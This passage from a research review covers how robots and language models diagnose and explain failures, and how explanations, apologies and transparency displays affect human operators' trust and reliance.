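Other planners look for the best movement that satisfies a list of constraints, such as keeping half a metre from walls. *A Fast Method for Explanations of Failures in Optimization-Based Robot Motion Planning* (Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) presents a method that traces a failure to a minimal set of these constraints and stays fast even when the list is long. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) reports that such explanations significantly improved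 trust and task performance in a study, but gives no numbers.

Once the robot has identified an obstacle, the operator still has to decide what to do about it. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes two related problems, finding the fewest obstacles to remove and finding the smallest distance to move them. "Move the van two metres" is a more useful message than "the van is in the way", but finding the fewest obstacles to remove can become impractical when there are many.

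### Learning from labelled failures

Engineers can train a program on examples instead of writing a check for each problem. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, did this with a simulated robot that moved household objects. They first drew a fault tree, which splits each type of failure into its possible causes. For instance, the robot might fail to detect an object because the object is missing or because something is hiding it. The tree had six causes, each with a remedy that a person could choose.

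The researchers simulated 60 failures in a kitchen and 12 in an office, and labelled each moment with a sentence. They then trained a neural network on the kitchen failures to produce these sentences from data such as the robot's speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action.

In the office, which had different objects, the network gave exactly the right explanation 81.81 per cent of the time on average. It was good at recognising that the arm couldn't plan a movement, but it often got the reason wrong, confusing an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. These two problems call for different help. A network trained on six causes is also likely to describe a seventh as one of those six.

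### Can a language model tell success from failure?

In 2023, Liu, Bahety and Song presented REFLECT, which summarised a robot's sensor records as text and used a language model to explain the failure. Qi, Wang and colleagues object in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) that converting images into symbols can lose the small visual details that reveal a failure.

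Newer systems give the video to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. Qi and colleagues trained one on many recordings labelled only "success" or "failure" and a smaller number with written explanations, which are expensive to collect. The model revises its answer over several rounds and selects the version with the highest confidence. It did better than earlier systems in the researchers' tests.

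Even detecting a failure from video remains difficult. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public collections. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77 per cent. No model exceeded 60 per cent on assembly tasks where success depended on close contact between parts.

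When the video was ambiguous, models tended to report success, which is the more dangerous error for an operator who isn't watching. More reasoning didn't correct this bias. Cropping the video to the area that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points, so part of the problem was locating that area.

Models that specialise in robot failures did worse than nearly all the general ones. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* that their specialised model detected failures with 98 per cent accuracy in their own test. Its balanced accuracy in *FailBench* was 59 per cent, because it called almost everything a failure. About 87 per cent of the recordings in the model's original collection were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored well there.

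In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on failures they created by altering successful runs. In *FailBench*, the model scored 85 per cent on one set of failures made this way, the highest of any model, but averaged only 63 per cent across all the collections. A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on recordings of its own robots, including plenty of successes.

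### How accurate is the diagnosis?

Detecting a failure does not require knowing its cause. Zeng and colleagues tested diagnosis on recordings of robot arms, as did *F4R* (2026). *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) used a simulated underwater vehicle, and *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) used simulated wheeled robots with faulty navigation software. These tasks are too different for the results to be ranked.

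| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Choose one of four types of failure | 91% after training on the same collection; 68% for the best model without it |
| *F4R* | Name the first step that failed and its cause, in 80 recordings | 86% |
| Halba and colleagues | Rank possible causes of a diving fault | True cause first in 43–75% of trials and in the top three in 85–90% |
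| Dan | Choose the cause from a list, using measurements of the robot | 29–40% |

The results for *F4R* and the underwater vehicle come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Dan's come from four newer or similar models. In *F4R*, a second attempt raised accuracy to 92.5 per cent, but an operator would first have to know that the original answer was wrong. The remaining errors occurred when the model mistook changes in lighting or camera position for events in the task.

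In Dan's experiment, the models received measurements that ruled out every cause except the true one and any that no available measurement could distinguish from it. When Dan also gave them a simulator's prediction of those measurements for every cause on the list, accuracy rose to between 95 and 100 per cent. The models then only had to compare the predicted and actual measurements, which a very simple program could also do. The models' own predictions didn't help, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out how each fault would affect the robot.

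About half of these robots had two faults, although the instructions didn't mention that possibility. One robot steered too weakly and lacked a limit on its speed commands. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ruled out the missing limit because the robot never exceeded its rated speed. But another line of code also limited the speed, so the robot would have stayed within its rated speed with or without the fault. As with the message about a position fix, evidence helps only if it would be different under another explanation.

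A successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis either. When Opus could read the code, 49 of its 50 repairs to robots with two faults passed every driving test, but only 17 removed both faults. Many of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation. Such a fault may have no effect until another part fails, and by then the operator could reasonably believe that engineers had already fixed it.

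### When the sensors can't settle it

Some failures leave too little evidence for any diagnosis. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand and pushes a door with the other. The door opens only if the robot holds the key turned while pushing hard enough. If the key hand is late, sensors on the pushing hand give much the same readings as when the push is too weak. Software with only those sensors would push harder instead of correcting the timing.

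The robot may also push both at the wrong time and too weakly. When the key hand was late, no passive sensor could reveal whether the push was also too weak, because the force needed to open the door was unknown. Software that named only one cause repaired 211 of 386 failures within two attempts. Another program corrected the apparent cause first and, if that failed, corrected both timing and force. It repaired 297, as many as a program that was given the true cause, though it repaired fewer at the first attempt (200 against 289). Treating the diagnosis as uncertain therefore works well when a second attempt is easy, as with a door, but less well when it requires another dive.

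In the same study, a vision-language model's answers depended on how the question was worded. The researchers asked in three different ways whether the key hand was late, and scored how well the answers separated late attempts from weak pushes. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model's internal activity contained the information, but with some wordings its answers did not reflect it. An operator typing a question under pressure would have no way to know which wording to use.

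### A good diagnosis and a bad decision

Halba and colleagues tested whether language models could decide what to do after a fault. In their simulation, a weight inside an underwater vehicle slips forward and pulls the nose down, as has happened on real vehicles. The elevator, a movable fin at the stern, can compensate for a shift of 5 millimetres but not 50, so the vehicle should continue its mission after the smaller shift and abort after the larger one. Four models each handled 120 trials, in which the fault occurred during either the descent or level cruising.

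GPT-5.5 correctly continued in more than 90 per cent of trials with the small shift, and aborted every time the large shift occurred during cruising. When the large shift occurred during descent, it aborted in only a third of trials. The vehicle was already pointing down by then, so the fault looked like normal behaviour and was harder to recognise.

The other models were small enough to run locally. The one that was best at diagnosis chose the right action in about 48 per cent of trials, slightly less often than a model that aborted every time. Software that finds the cause may therefore still recommend the wrong response. Every trial involved the same kind of fault, so the study can't show how often the models would blame a shifted weight when something else was wrong.

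### Which details help people identify a fault?

Even a correct diagnosis needs suitable wording. Das and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, excluding ten who identified every fault without help. Participants chose a cause and a remedy for six failures without explanations, then for 12 more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

When an object was hidden, the shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find it. Other versions added the circumstances (the object was hidden from view), the last successful action (the robot had finished scanning), or both.

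People identified the cause of a failure significantly better when the explanation included the circumstances than when it didn't. Explanations with the circumstances also helped people choose a remedy, compared with no explanation. Mentioning the robot's previous action seemed to help too. However, the researchers combined the group told only the previous action with the group also told the circumstances, so the circumstances may account for some of the benefit. The fullest explanation helped people identify both internal faults and faults visible in the robot's surroundings. A remote operator may be unable to see either kind.

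In a second study, 41 people judged failures in the office. Those who saw the neural network's explanations improved significantly more at identifying the cause than those who saw none (p < .001). Their improvement did not differ significantly from that of people who saw explanations written by the researchers, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of significance (p = .06). The researchers had chosen the best of ten networks by testing them on the same office failures, so the chosen network might do worse in a new building.

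Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted these explanations for a remote inspection robot. They analysed 238 sets of responses from members of the public, who watched videos of a simulated robot moving around a gas station. Each participant saw two successful missions and five failures. After each video, they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Finally, they completed a trust questionnaire.

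Each participant saw one of five styles. The table paraphrases the messages for a robot with a low battery and shows each style's effect compared with the control message.

| Content of the message | Low-battery example | Correct identification | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only (control) | It was meant to travel from A to B | – | – | – |
| Failed action | It could not follow its path | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
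| Failed action and circumstances | It could not reach its destination because power was low | Improved | Increased | No significant change |
| Failed action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | No significant change | Increased | No significant change |
| Action, history and circumstances | It set off, then slowed to a stop because power was low | Improved | Increased | Increased |

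The message with history but no circumstances is the most worrying. It made people more confident, but their answers were slightly, though not significantly, less accurate on average. Its detailed account of the robot slowing down may have felt like an explanation even though it left out the battery. An operator who is confident about the wrong cause has less reason to check the voltage.

The improvement in accuracy is less surprising, since messages that included the circumstances essentially gave participants the answer. It shows that people will use a stated cause, but not that they understand the robot well enough to diagnose a new fault. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to an invented cause, because all the explanations were true.

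Only the fullest message led to significantly more trust than the control. Robb and colleagues measured trust once, at the end, so the result doesn't show whether trust recovered after each failure. It is also unclear whether more trust was appropriate, since the robot had failed five of seven missions.

These participants were lay people watching videos, with no robot to recover and no stake in the outcome. An experienced operator might recognise "slowed to a stop" as a sign of a weak battery and find the full account too long. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and the underwater specialists who preferred several brief reasons lend it some support.

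### What an operator can act on

An operator needs to know the likely cause of a failure, the evidence for it, what remains uncertain and the available ways to recover. In *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), the robot's messages pair a cause with a request. For example, the robot reports that an object is too heavy and asks a person to carry it. This works well when someone is beside the robot, but a remote operator may have to choose between several slower or more expensive remedies.

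For the robot that stopped short of the gauge, a useful message might be, "The battery is probably too weak to continue (70 per cent). Voltage fell as the robot slowed, and the path ahead is clear. A dragging brake could have the same effect (30 per cent). The robot can drive to the nearest charger or wait for a technician." The operator can check the voltage and the camera view and see that neither rules out a dragging brake.

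The best response may depend on the less likely cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving to the charger costs £20, but a dragging brake would strand the robot in a tunnel and add £2,000 for its recovery. A technician costs £400 and can deal with either fault. If the chance of a brake fault is 30 per cent, driving there has an expected cost of £20 + 0.3 × £2,000 = £620, so the operator should send the technician even though the battery is the more likely cause. Driving is cheaper only if the chance of a brake fault is below 19 per cent, and the operator could not make this comparison if the message mentioned only the battery.

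## Does explaining a failure or refusal restore trust?

In most experiments, trust drops sharply when a robot fails, then recovers partly or fully as the robot does its job. According to the review *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, the drop may make trust match the system's abilities more closely, or it may go too far and result in undertrust. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports an exception to the usual pattern, in which trust fell while the robot made no errors and rose after it made some.

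A robot's later successes can restore some trust even if the robot says nothing. Studies therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanation to show that an explanation helped restore trust.

### How much does an explanation add?

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a refusal rather than a fault. Thirty-eight people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate, and some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with one of these fires because it was helping someone evacuate, which the player couldn't see. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. It came to help after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

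| Average trust (1–10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Players who heard only "I'm busy" regained 1.95 of the 3.85 points of trust they had lost, so working with the robot again restored about half of it. Players who heard the reason regained nearly all of theirs. The difference between the groups at the end of the game was significant (p = .026), but with 19 people in each group, its size is uncertain. "I'm busy" is also a curt reply to someone facing a fire, so politeness may account for part of the difference.

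A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides much less evidence that the reason helped. Scores started at just over 70 in both groups and fell by 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the fall without the reason was statistically significant, but the two falls were almost the same size.

Trust dropped by a similar amount in both groups, and the explanation's benefit appeared only later. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal before they think about the reason for it. This delay matters for remote operators because an operator who is going to take over may do so during that first reaction.

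Other studies found that an explanation can reduce the initial drop in trust. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path on one search and left it on a later one. The robot discussed each search with its human teammate afterwards, and the study compared four ways of handling the explanation. Trust fell after the robot left its path, but it fell least when the robot explained why and referred to what it had noticed in its surroundings.

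In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the mission's success. Eighty-two people carried out a virtual military mission with a robot that left the agreed route. Half heard regular updates, including the reason for the detour, and the other half heard nothing. The mission then ended either better or worse than it would have under the original plan.

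Right after the detour, people who had heard the reason for it rated the robot 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had not. Ratings had dropped only in the group given no explanation. By the end, ratings were 0.8 points higher with the explanation and 1.6 points higher with a good outcome. People who had lost trust over the unexplained detour regained much of it when the mission succeeded.

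The robot in this study took a different route, whereas the one in the firefighting game left its teammate without help, which may be why giving a reason prevented the drop in only one of the studies. The updates raised ratings by about as much when the detour ruined the mission as when it improved it. Operators need reasons that help them recognise a poor detour, although even a sensible one can end badly.

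### What does success do without an explanation?

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. The robot never explained itself. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot).

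In the first video, the robot failed, failed and then succeeded, or simply succeeded. The table shows the average change in score afterwards.

| What the robot did first | Video ended there | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
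| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no error | – | +1.31 |

On average, scores fell by 1.64 points when the video ended in failure and rose by 1.12 when it ended in success, a difference of 2.76 (p < .001). If the robot succeeded in the end, an earlier failure made no detectable difference. There is weaker evidence that some failures lowered scores more than others, because that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The flask failure is also unusual because 42 per cent of the people who saw it thought the robot had done its job.

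Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95 per cent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored 0.70 points lower than the rest (3.88 against 4.58), a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They had also seen one fewer success, so they may have been judging the robot's record fairly rather than holding the first failure against it.

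The experiment had no group that heard an explanation, so it can't show whether one would have closed the gap. It does show that people can regain confidence quickly without one, at least when they have to watch what happens next. But Violette and colleagues note that someone who saw the robot pick up the stapler might stop it and never see it correct the mistake. Similarly, an operator who aborts whenever an underwater vehicle climbs won't see it take its position fix and dive again. An explanation could help by persuading the operator to wait and see what happens.

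### Admitting a mistake and correcting it

Robots often explain a mistake and correct it at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two people are responding to. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Each participant saw three reactions, one per failure:

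- **No awareness:** the robot carried on as if nothing had happened.
- **Partial awareness:** it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
- **Full awareness:** it named the error and apologised. If it had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, it also corrected the mistake.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it significantly more with partial or full awareness than with none (p < .001 in each case). Partial and full awareness did not differ significantly. Neither helped after a freeze, which some participants had mistaken for processing time and which left nothing to fix.

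People trusted the full-awareness robot more than the silent one, but it gave a cause, an apology and a repair together, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanation alone. They trusted the partial-awareness robot almost as much, although it named no cause and repaired nothing. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from admitting the problem, apologising or telling people what to do. However, the study had only about 18 failures for each combination of fault and reaction, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the diagnosis or the repair.

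Trust ratings also don't capture some of the harm caused by the robot's silence. One participant said they hadn't known what to do next. Another began to think they had misread the puzzle after the robot misplaced a piece. A remote operator can't check in person, so they could easily make the same mistake and think they had misread their map.

The researchers measured trust after the three puzzles with failures but not after the successful ones in between, so their results show how a robot's reaction limits the loss of trust but provide little evidence about its recovery. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on recovery, in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing.

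### Apologies and promises

Explanations and apologies appear to be the best verbal remedies, but they restore little trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Every study included a control group whose robot made no attempt to repair trust. The overall benefit was statistically significant, but Esterwood considers it so small as to be "not practically meaningful".

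An apology may also affect people's feelings more than their expectations of the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust after a success, a scripted failure and an apology. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Those with a pessimistic outlook cared more about seeing the robot correct the problem. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now*, found that denying responsibility made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

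Promising to do better is a risky way to restore trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which such a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) found in an online experiment that a robot that broke its promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. The failures were mismatches between what the robot said and its non-verbal signals, so the result may not apply directly to a stranded vehicle. It is still plausible, because a broken promise gives people a second reason for distrust.

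Every kind of message seems to become less effective after repeated failures. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised after its mistakes. According to the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked, none of these responses fully restored trust after three mistakes.

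| Response to a failure | Effect on trust | What an operator learns about the next mission |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Small benefit on average; larger in some studies of refusals and detours | Useful if it says whether the cause remains |
| Apology | Small benefit on average | Nothing |
| Promise | May help at first, but costs trust if the robot breaks it | Nothing, unless someone has fixed the fault |
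| Correction or later success | Often restores most of the trust | The robot can do the task, though the fault may return |

### What if the fault will happen again?

Restored trust is a success only if the robot is trustworthy, but most of these studies count it as a success in itself. Kox and colleagues describe a loss of trust after an error as logical and functional.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection robot with a worn battery gets stranded on one in four long trips. Each recovery costs £2,000, while sending a technician instead costs £400. Ignoring running costs, the robot costs an average of £500 a trip, so the operator should send the technician. An apology that persuades the operator to use the robot again therefore costs them an average of £100 a trip. If a new battery then cuts the risk to 2 per cent, the robot costs only £40 a trip, and an operator who still distrusts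 it wastes £360 each time. The same apology would now help, by persuading the operator to use the robot.

An experiment in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles this example. Forty-four people each went on two virtual military missions, following a guide that was supposed to steer them around explosives. The guide was a robot for half of them and a human character for the rest, which made no significant difference. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide admitted on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and said on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

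Ratings of the guide's ability fell from 4.0 out of 5 to 2.4 after the explosion, then rose to 3.0 after the message about the sensor. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, since the study had no group without an explanation. The message gave people no reason to think the guide more capable, because a sensor that was too weak for one explosive would probably be too weak for the next. Ratings of the guide's honesty and goodwill recovered almost completely, which is easier to justify because the guide had admitted a fault.

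The other message partly failed to restore trust, because it lowered people's belief that the guide had their interests at heart, from 3.2 to 2.7. But it arguably gave them more useful information than the first message, since it told them that the guide would put speed ahead of their safety. The firefighting robot had also made a deliberate choice, but it had chosen to rescue someone, so a player who learned of this could reasonably trust it more.

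People may rely on a faulty robot again even without being persuaded to. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment in which an evacuation robot guided participants well or badly in a demonstration, before a staged fire alarm with smoke. Participants followed the robot during the alarm even if it had failed in the demonstration, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. A fluent explanation could make people even more likely to follow a faulty robot.

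Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before trying to repair people's trust, because they could otherwise lose that trust permanently. Trying too early is more dangerous if it works, because people then rely on a robot that is about to fail again.

A team can't wait for trust to be perfectly repaired during an emergency. Webb and colleagues recommend aiming for "satisficing" trust, meaning enough trust to carry on working together, and point out that this may also avoid overtrust. That target is sensible for a robot that was busy for 30 seconds, but if a fault keeps recurring, the operator still needs to know which tasks the robot can do safely.

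### What should the explanation include?

An operator can learn from later successes whether a fault has gone, but this takes a long time if the fault is rare. To rule out a failure rate of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, the operator would need 149 consecutive successes, because a vehicle that fails on 2 per cent of its missions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many without a failure (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). Most people in Violette and colleagues' study were willing to bet on the robot after two successes, which is reasonable when the alternative is a coin flip, but two successes would be a poor reason to send out an expensive vehicle with a suspected leak.

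An explanation can justify confidence sooner if it covers whether the cause is still present and which tasks it affects, as well as the cause itself and the evidence for it. For the inspection robot, the message might be, "The battery was too weak for the distance, and nobody has replaced it. Trips under 300 metres should be safe. On longer trips, the chance of stopping again is about 25 per cent." This should lower trust in the robot for long trips without changing it for short ones. After someone replaces the battery, the robot could report the new one's voltage under load, which is better evidence than an apology that the problem is fixed.

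Explaining a refusal requires slightly different content. The operator needs to know what the robot is doing instead, how long it will take, and whether it would make the same choice again. The firefighting robot told players only what it was doing instead. They also couldn't check whether anyone needed rescuing, so a robot that was just stuck could have regained their trust by saying the same thing.

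In the puzzle experiment, people rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from the first than when the same failure recurred, though trust did not differ significantly. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a repeated fault seems confined to one part of the robot. That may be a fair inference, but it shouldn't reassure an operator whose next mission depends on that part.

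None of these studies tested whether trust came to match the robot's later reliability. Violette and colleagues came fairly close by using bets, but their robot never failed again after the first video and never explained anything. The best evidence comes from the reconnaissance experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which the camera stayed faulty throughout and the more informative messages helped people tell good advice from bad. But those messages came with every recommendation, so the experiments didn't test an explanation given after a failure.

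A direct test would separately vary whether the robot explains the failure and whether anyone has fixed the cause. Researchers would then record how often people use the robot on later tasks. With a good explanation, people would return to the repaired robot and avoid the faulty one, at least for the tasks that the fault affects. Running this test in the firefighting game would require some of the robots to refuse again.

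## Do explanations lead operators to rely on the robot only when it is right?

An operator usually has to judge each of a robot's recommendations before anyone knows whether it is right. An explanation improves reliance if it leads operators to accept more of the robot's good advice and reject more of its bad advice. In the reconnaissance experiments by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, the more informative messages had both effects. In most other experiments that measured these effects separately, people accepted more good advice but didn't reliably catch more mistakes.

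### How a gain in accuracy can hide missed errors

Explanations can help operators make more correct decisions overall while also leading them to accept more of the robot's mistakes. In an invented example, a robot makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and ten wrong. Operators who see only the recommendations accept 72 of the right ones and reject seven of the wrong ones, so they make 79 correct decisions. Operators who also see explanations accept 86 of the right ones and reject four of the wrong ones, so they make 90 correct decisions, but they accept six wrong recommendations instead of three. A researcher who reported only the number of correct decisions would call the explanations a success and miss the increase in accepted mistakes.

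Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error costs. If a needless rejection wastes £1,000 and an accepted mistake costs £20,000, the explanations raise the total cost from £78,000 to £124,000. They save money only if an accepted mistake costs less than about 4.7 times as much as a needless rejection. In the earlier underwater vehicle example, a loss cost 50 times as much as an abort.

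Researchers often separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of good advice that people accept and F the share of bad advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and a negative bias means they lean towards agreeing. In the example, the operators become much more inclined to agree (bias goes from −0.16 to −0.98) but barely better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity goes from 1.37 to 1.45). Sensitivity can rise even when people catch no more mistakes, because it also increases when they accept more good advice.

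### Too much reasoning on a convoy route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can help people catch mistakes, and that a little more detail can undo the benefit. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, of which 12 were right. Participants should have rejected the other six because of information from a commander.

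The first experiment split 60 people into three groups of 20. One group saw only the agent's recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both, plus the age of the underlying information, such as one hour or six. The map for all three groups showed hazards on the current route but not on the detour. In a second experiment with 60 other people, the map showed hazards on both routes, and the longer messages explained how the agent had weighed them.

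| Hazards on the map | Message from the agent | Good advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 14.1 |
| Current route | With reason | 91% | 81% | 15.7 |
| Current route | With reason and age of information | 94% | 56% | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Recommendation only | 69% | 83% | 13.2 |
| Both routes | With reason | 68% | 85% | 13.3 |
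| Both routes | With reason and age of information | 74% | 75% | 13.4 |

(The published averages for the first experiment don't quite add up, but the discrepancies are small.)

In the first experiment, giving the reason cut the number of wrong detours people accepted from 3.25 to 1.14 out of six (p = .001). They did not reject significantly more good advice, so their reliance was better calibrated. But when the message also gave the age of the information, people accepted 2.65 wrong detours, significantly more than with the reason alone (p = .016).

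Wright and colleagues think the extra detail made the messages ambiguous and so encouraged complacency, here meaning accepting advice without enough scrutiny. This is plausible, because someone who learns that a report is six hours old can use that fact only if they know how quickly such reports go out of date. Similarly, an operator told the age of an underwater vehicle's last position fix would need to know how fast its position error grows.

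A designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would have chosen the wrong one. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 with the recommendation alone, 54.4 with the reason and 61.6 with the reason and the age. The group shown the reason without the age caught the most mistakes but gave the lowest ratings, though only the difference between the last two averages was significant.

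In the second experiment, the messages made no significant difference to either kind of decision. With the map alone, participants already rejected about five in six wrong detours, so giving a reason could improve little on that, but they also rejected nearly a third of the good ones. Overall accuracy can be misleading here. Of the two groups that saw only recommendations, the one with less information on its map made more correct decisions (14.1 against 13.2) but accepted more than three times as many wrong detours.

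The fuller map seems mainly to have made people more willing to overrule the agent. Sensitivity, estimated roughly from the group averages, was about 1.4 with the simpler map and 1.5 with the fuller one, compared with 2.2 for the simpler map with reasons. The comparison is only suggestive because these were different groups of people in different experiments.

Results also varied a good deal from person to person. In the second experiment, people with less working memory accepted more wrong advice, and those with a more complacent attitude to automation made fewer correct decisions. These traits accounted for about 8 and 14 per cent of the variation respectively. Across the two experiments, the researchers also lost five participants who fell asleep during their sessions, which suggests that supervising a convoy can be dull.

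### Accepting more good advice without catching more mistakes

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, also tested transparency, with people who chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles. An agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission, and every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Performance and trust both increased with transparency. Agreeing with the agent more often would not have raised performance by much, because participants would have accepted more of its wrong advice as well.

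Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have since run a series of experiments with a similar task. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send on a mission. They consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, then adjust for hazards on each route, such as a storm. Software recommends one vehicle. The more transparent display shows how the software calculated its scores and which hazards it included.

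One of these experiments, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had 131 students each complete 200 missions with software that was right 75 per cent of the time. With the more transparent display, they accepted more good advice (p < .001), but the amount of bad advice they rejected did not detectably change. Their sensitivity improved, and their bias towards agreeing also grew. The title is accurate, but an employer worried about missed faults would need to know that the improvement came from accepting more good advice.

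The result is a little surprising, because the display contained what people needed to find the mistakes. If the software had overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from its chart. But participants had to compare the chart with the map to notice this, and they had at most 25 seconds for the whole decision. The chart also put a green border around the vehicle that the software had scored as better, which could be the wrong one, so a mistaken recommendation could look as well supported as a correct one.

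In the convoy task, participants could catch a mistake by comparing the agent's stated reason with what the commander had just reported, without checking the software's calculations. This may be why a reason helped people reject wrong advice there but not in the vehicle task. If so, explanations should be most useful when the operator knows something that the robot doesn't. But this may not always hold, since reasons added nothing in the second convoy experiment once the map was informative enough.

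### Would a confidence label help?

About half of the 131 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels appeared equally often, so at those rates, 100 missions would contain five mistakes labelled "highly" confident and 20 labelled "somewhat" confident. Someone with time to check only half the missions could check the "somewhat" confident ones and cover 20 of the 25 mistakes.

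Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. They rejected more of the low-confidence advice, both good and bad, and took longer to decide. The more transparent display helped them tell good advice from bad, but not significantly more on low-confidence missions than on high-confidence ones. Rejecting low-confidence advice without checking it makes little sense here, because there were only two vehicles to choose from, and following advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still better than choosing the other vehicle.

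*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information did reduce overreliance. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots who always rejected it were usually correct. A confidence label can therefore improve decisions either by being so low that the operator should reject the advice on that basis alone, or by prompting the operator to look for more evidence. The labels shown to the students never fell that low, and any extra checking they prompted did not make decisions more accurate overall.

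### Does it matter how reliable the robot is?

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people software that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Each participant completed 120 missions with one of two displays. Both showed the software's final scores, but only the more transparent one showed how the software had calculated them.

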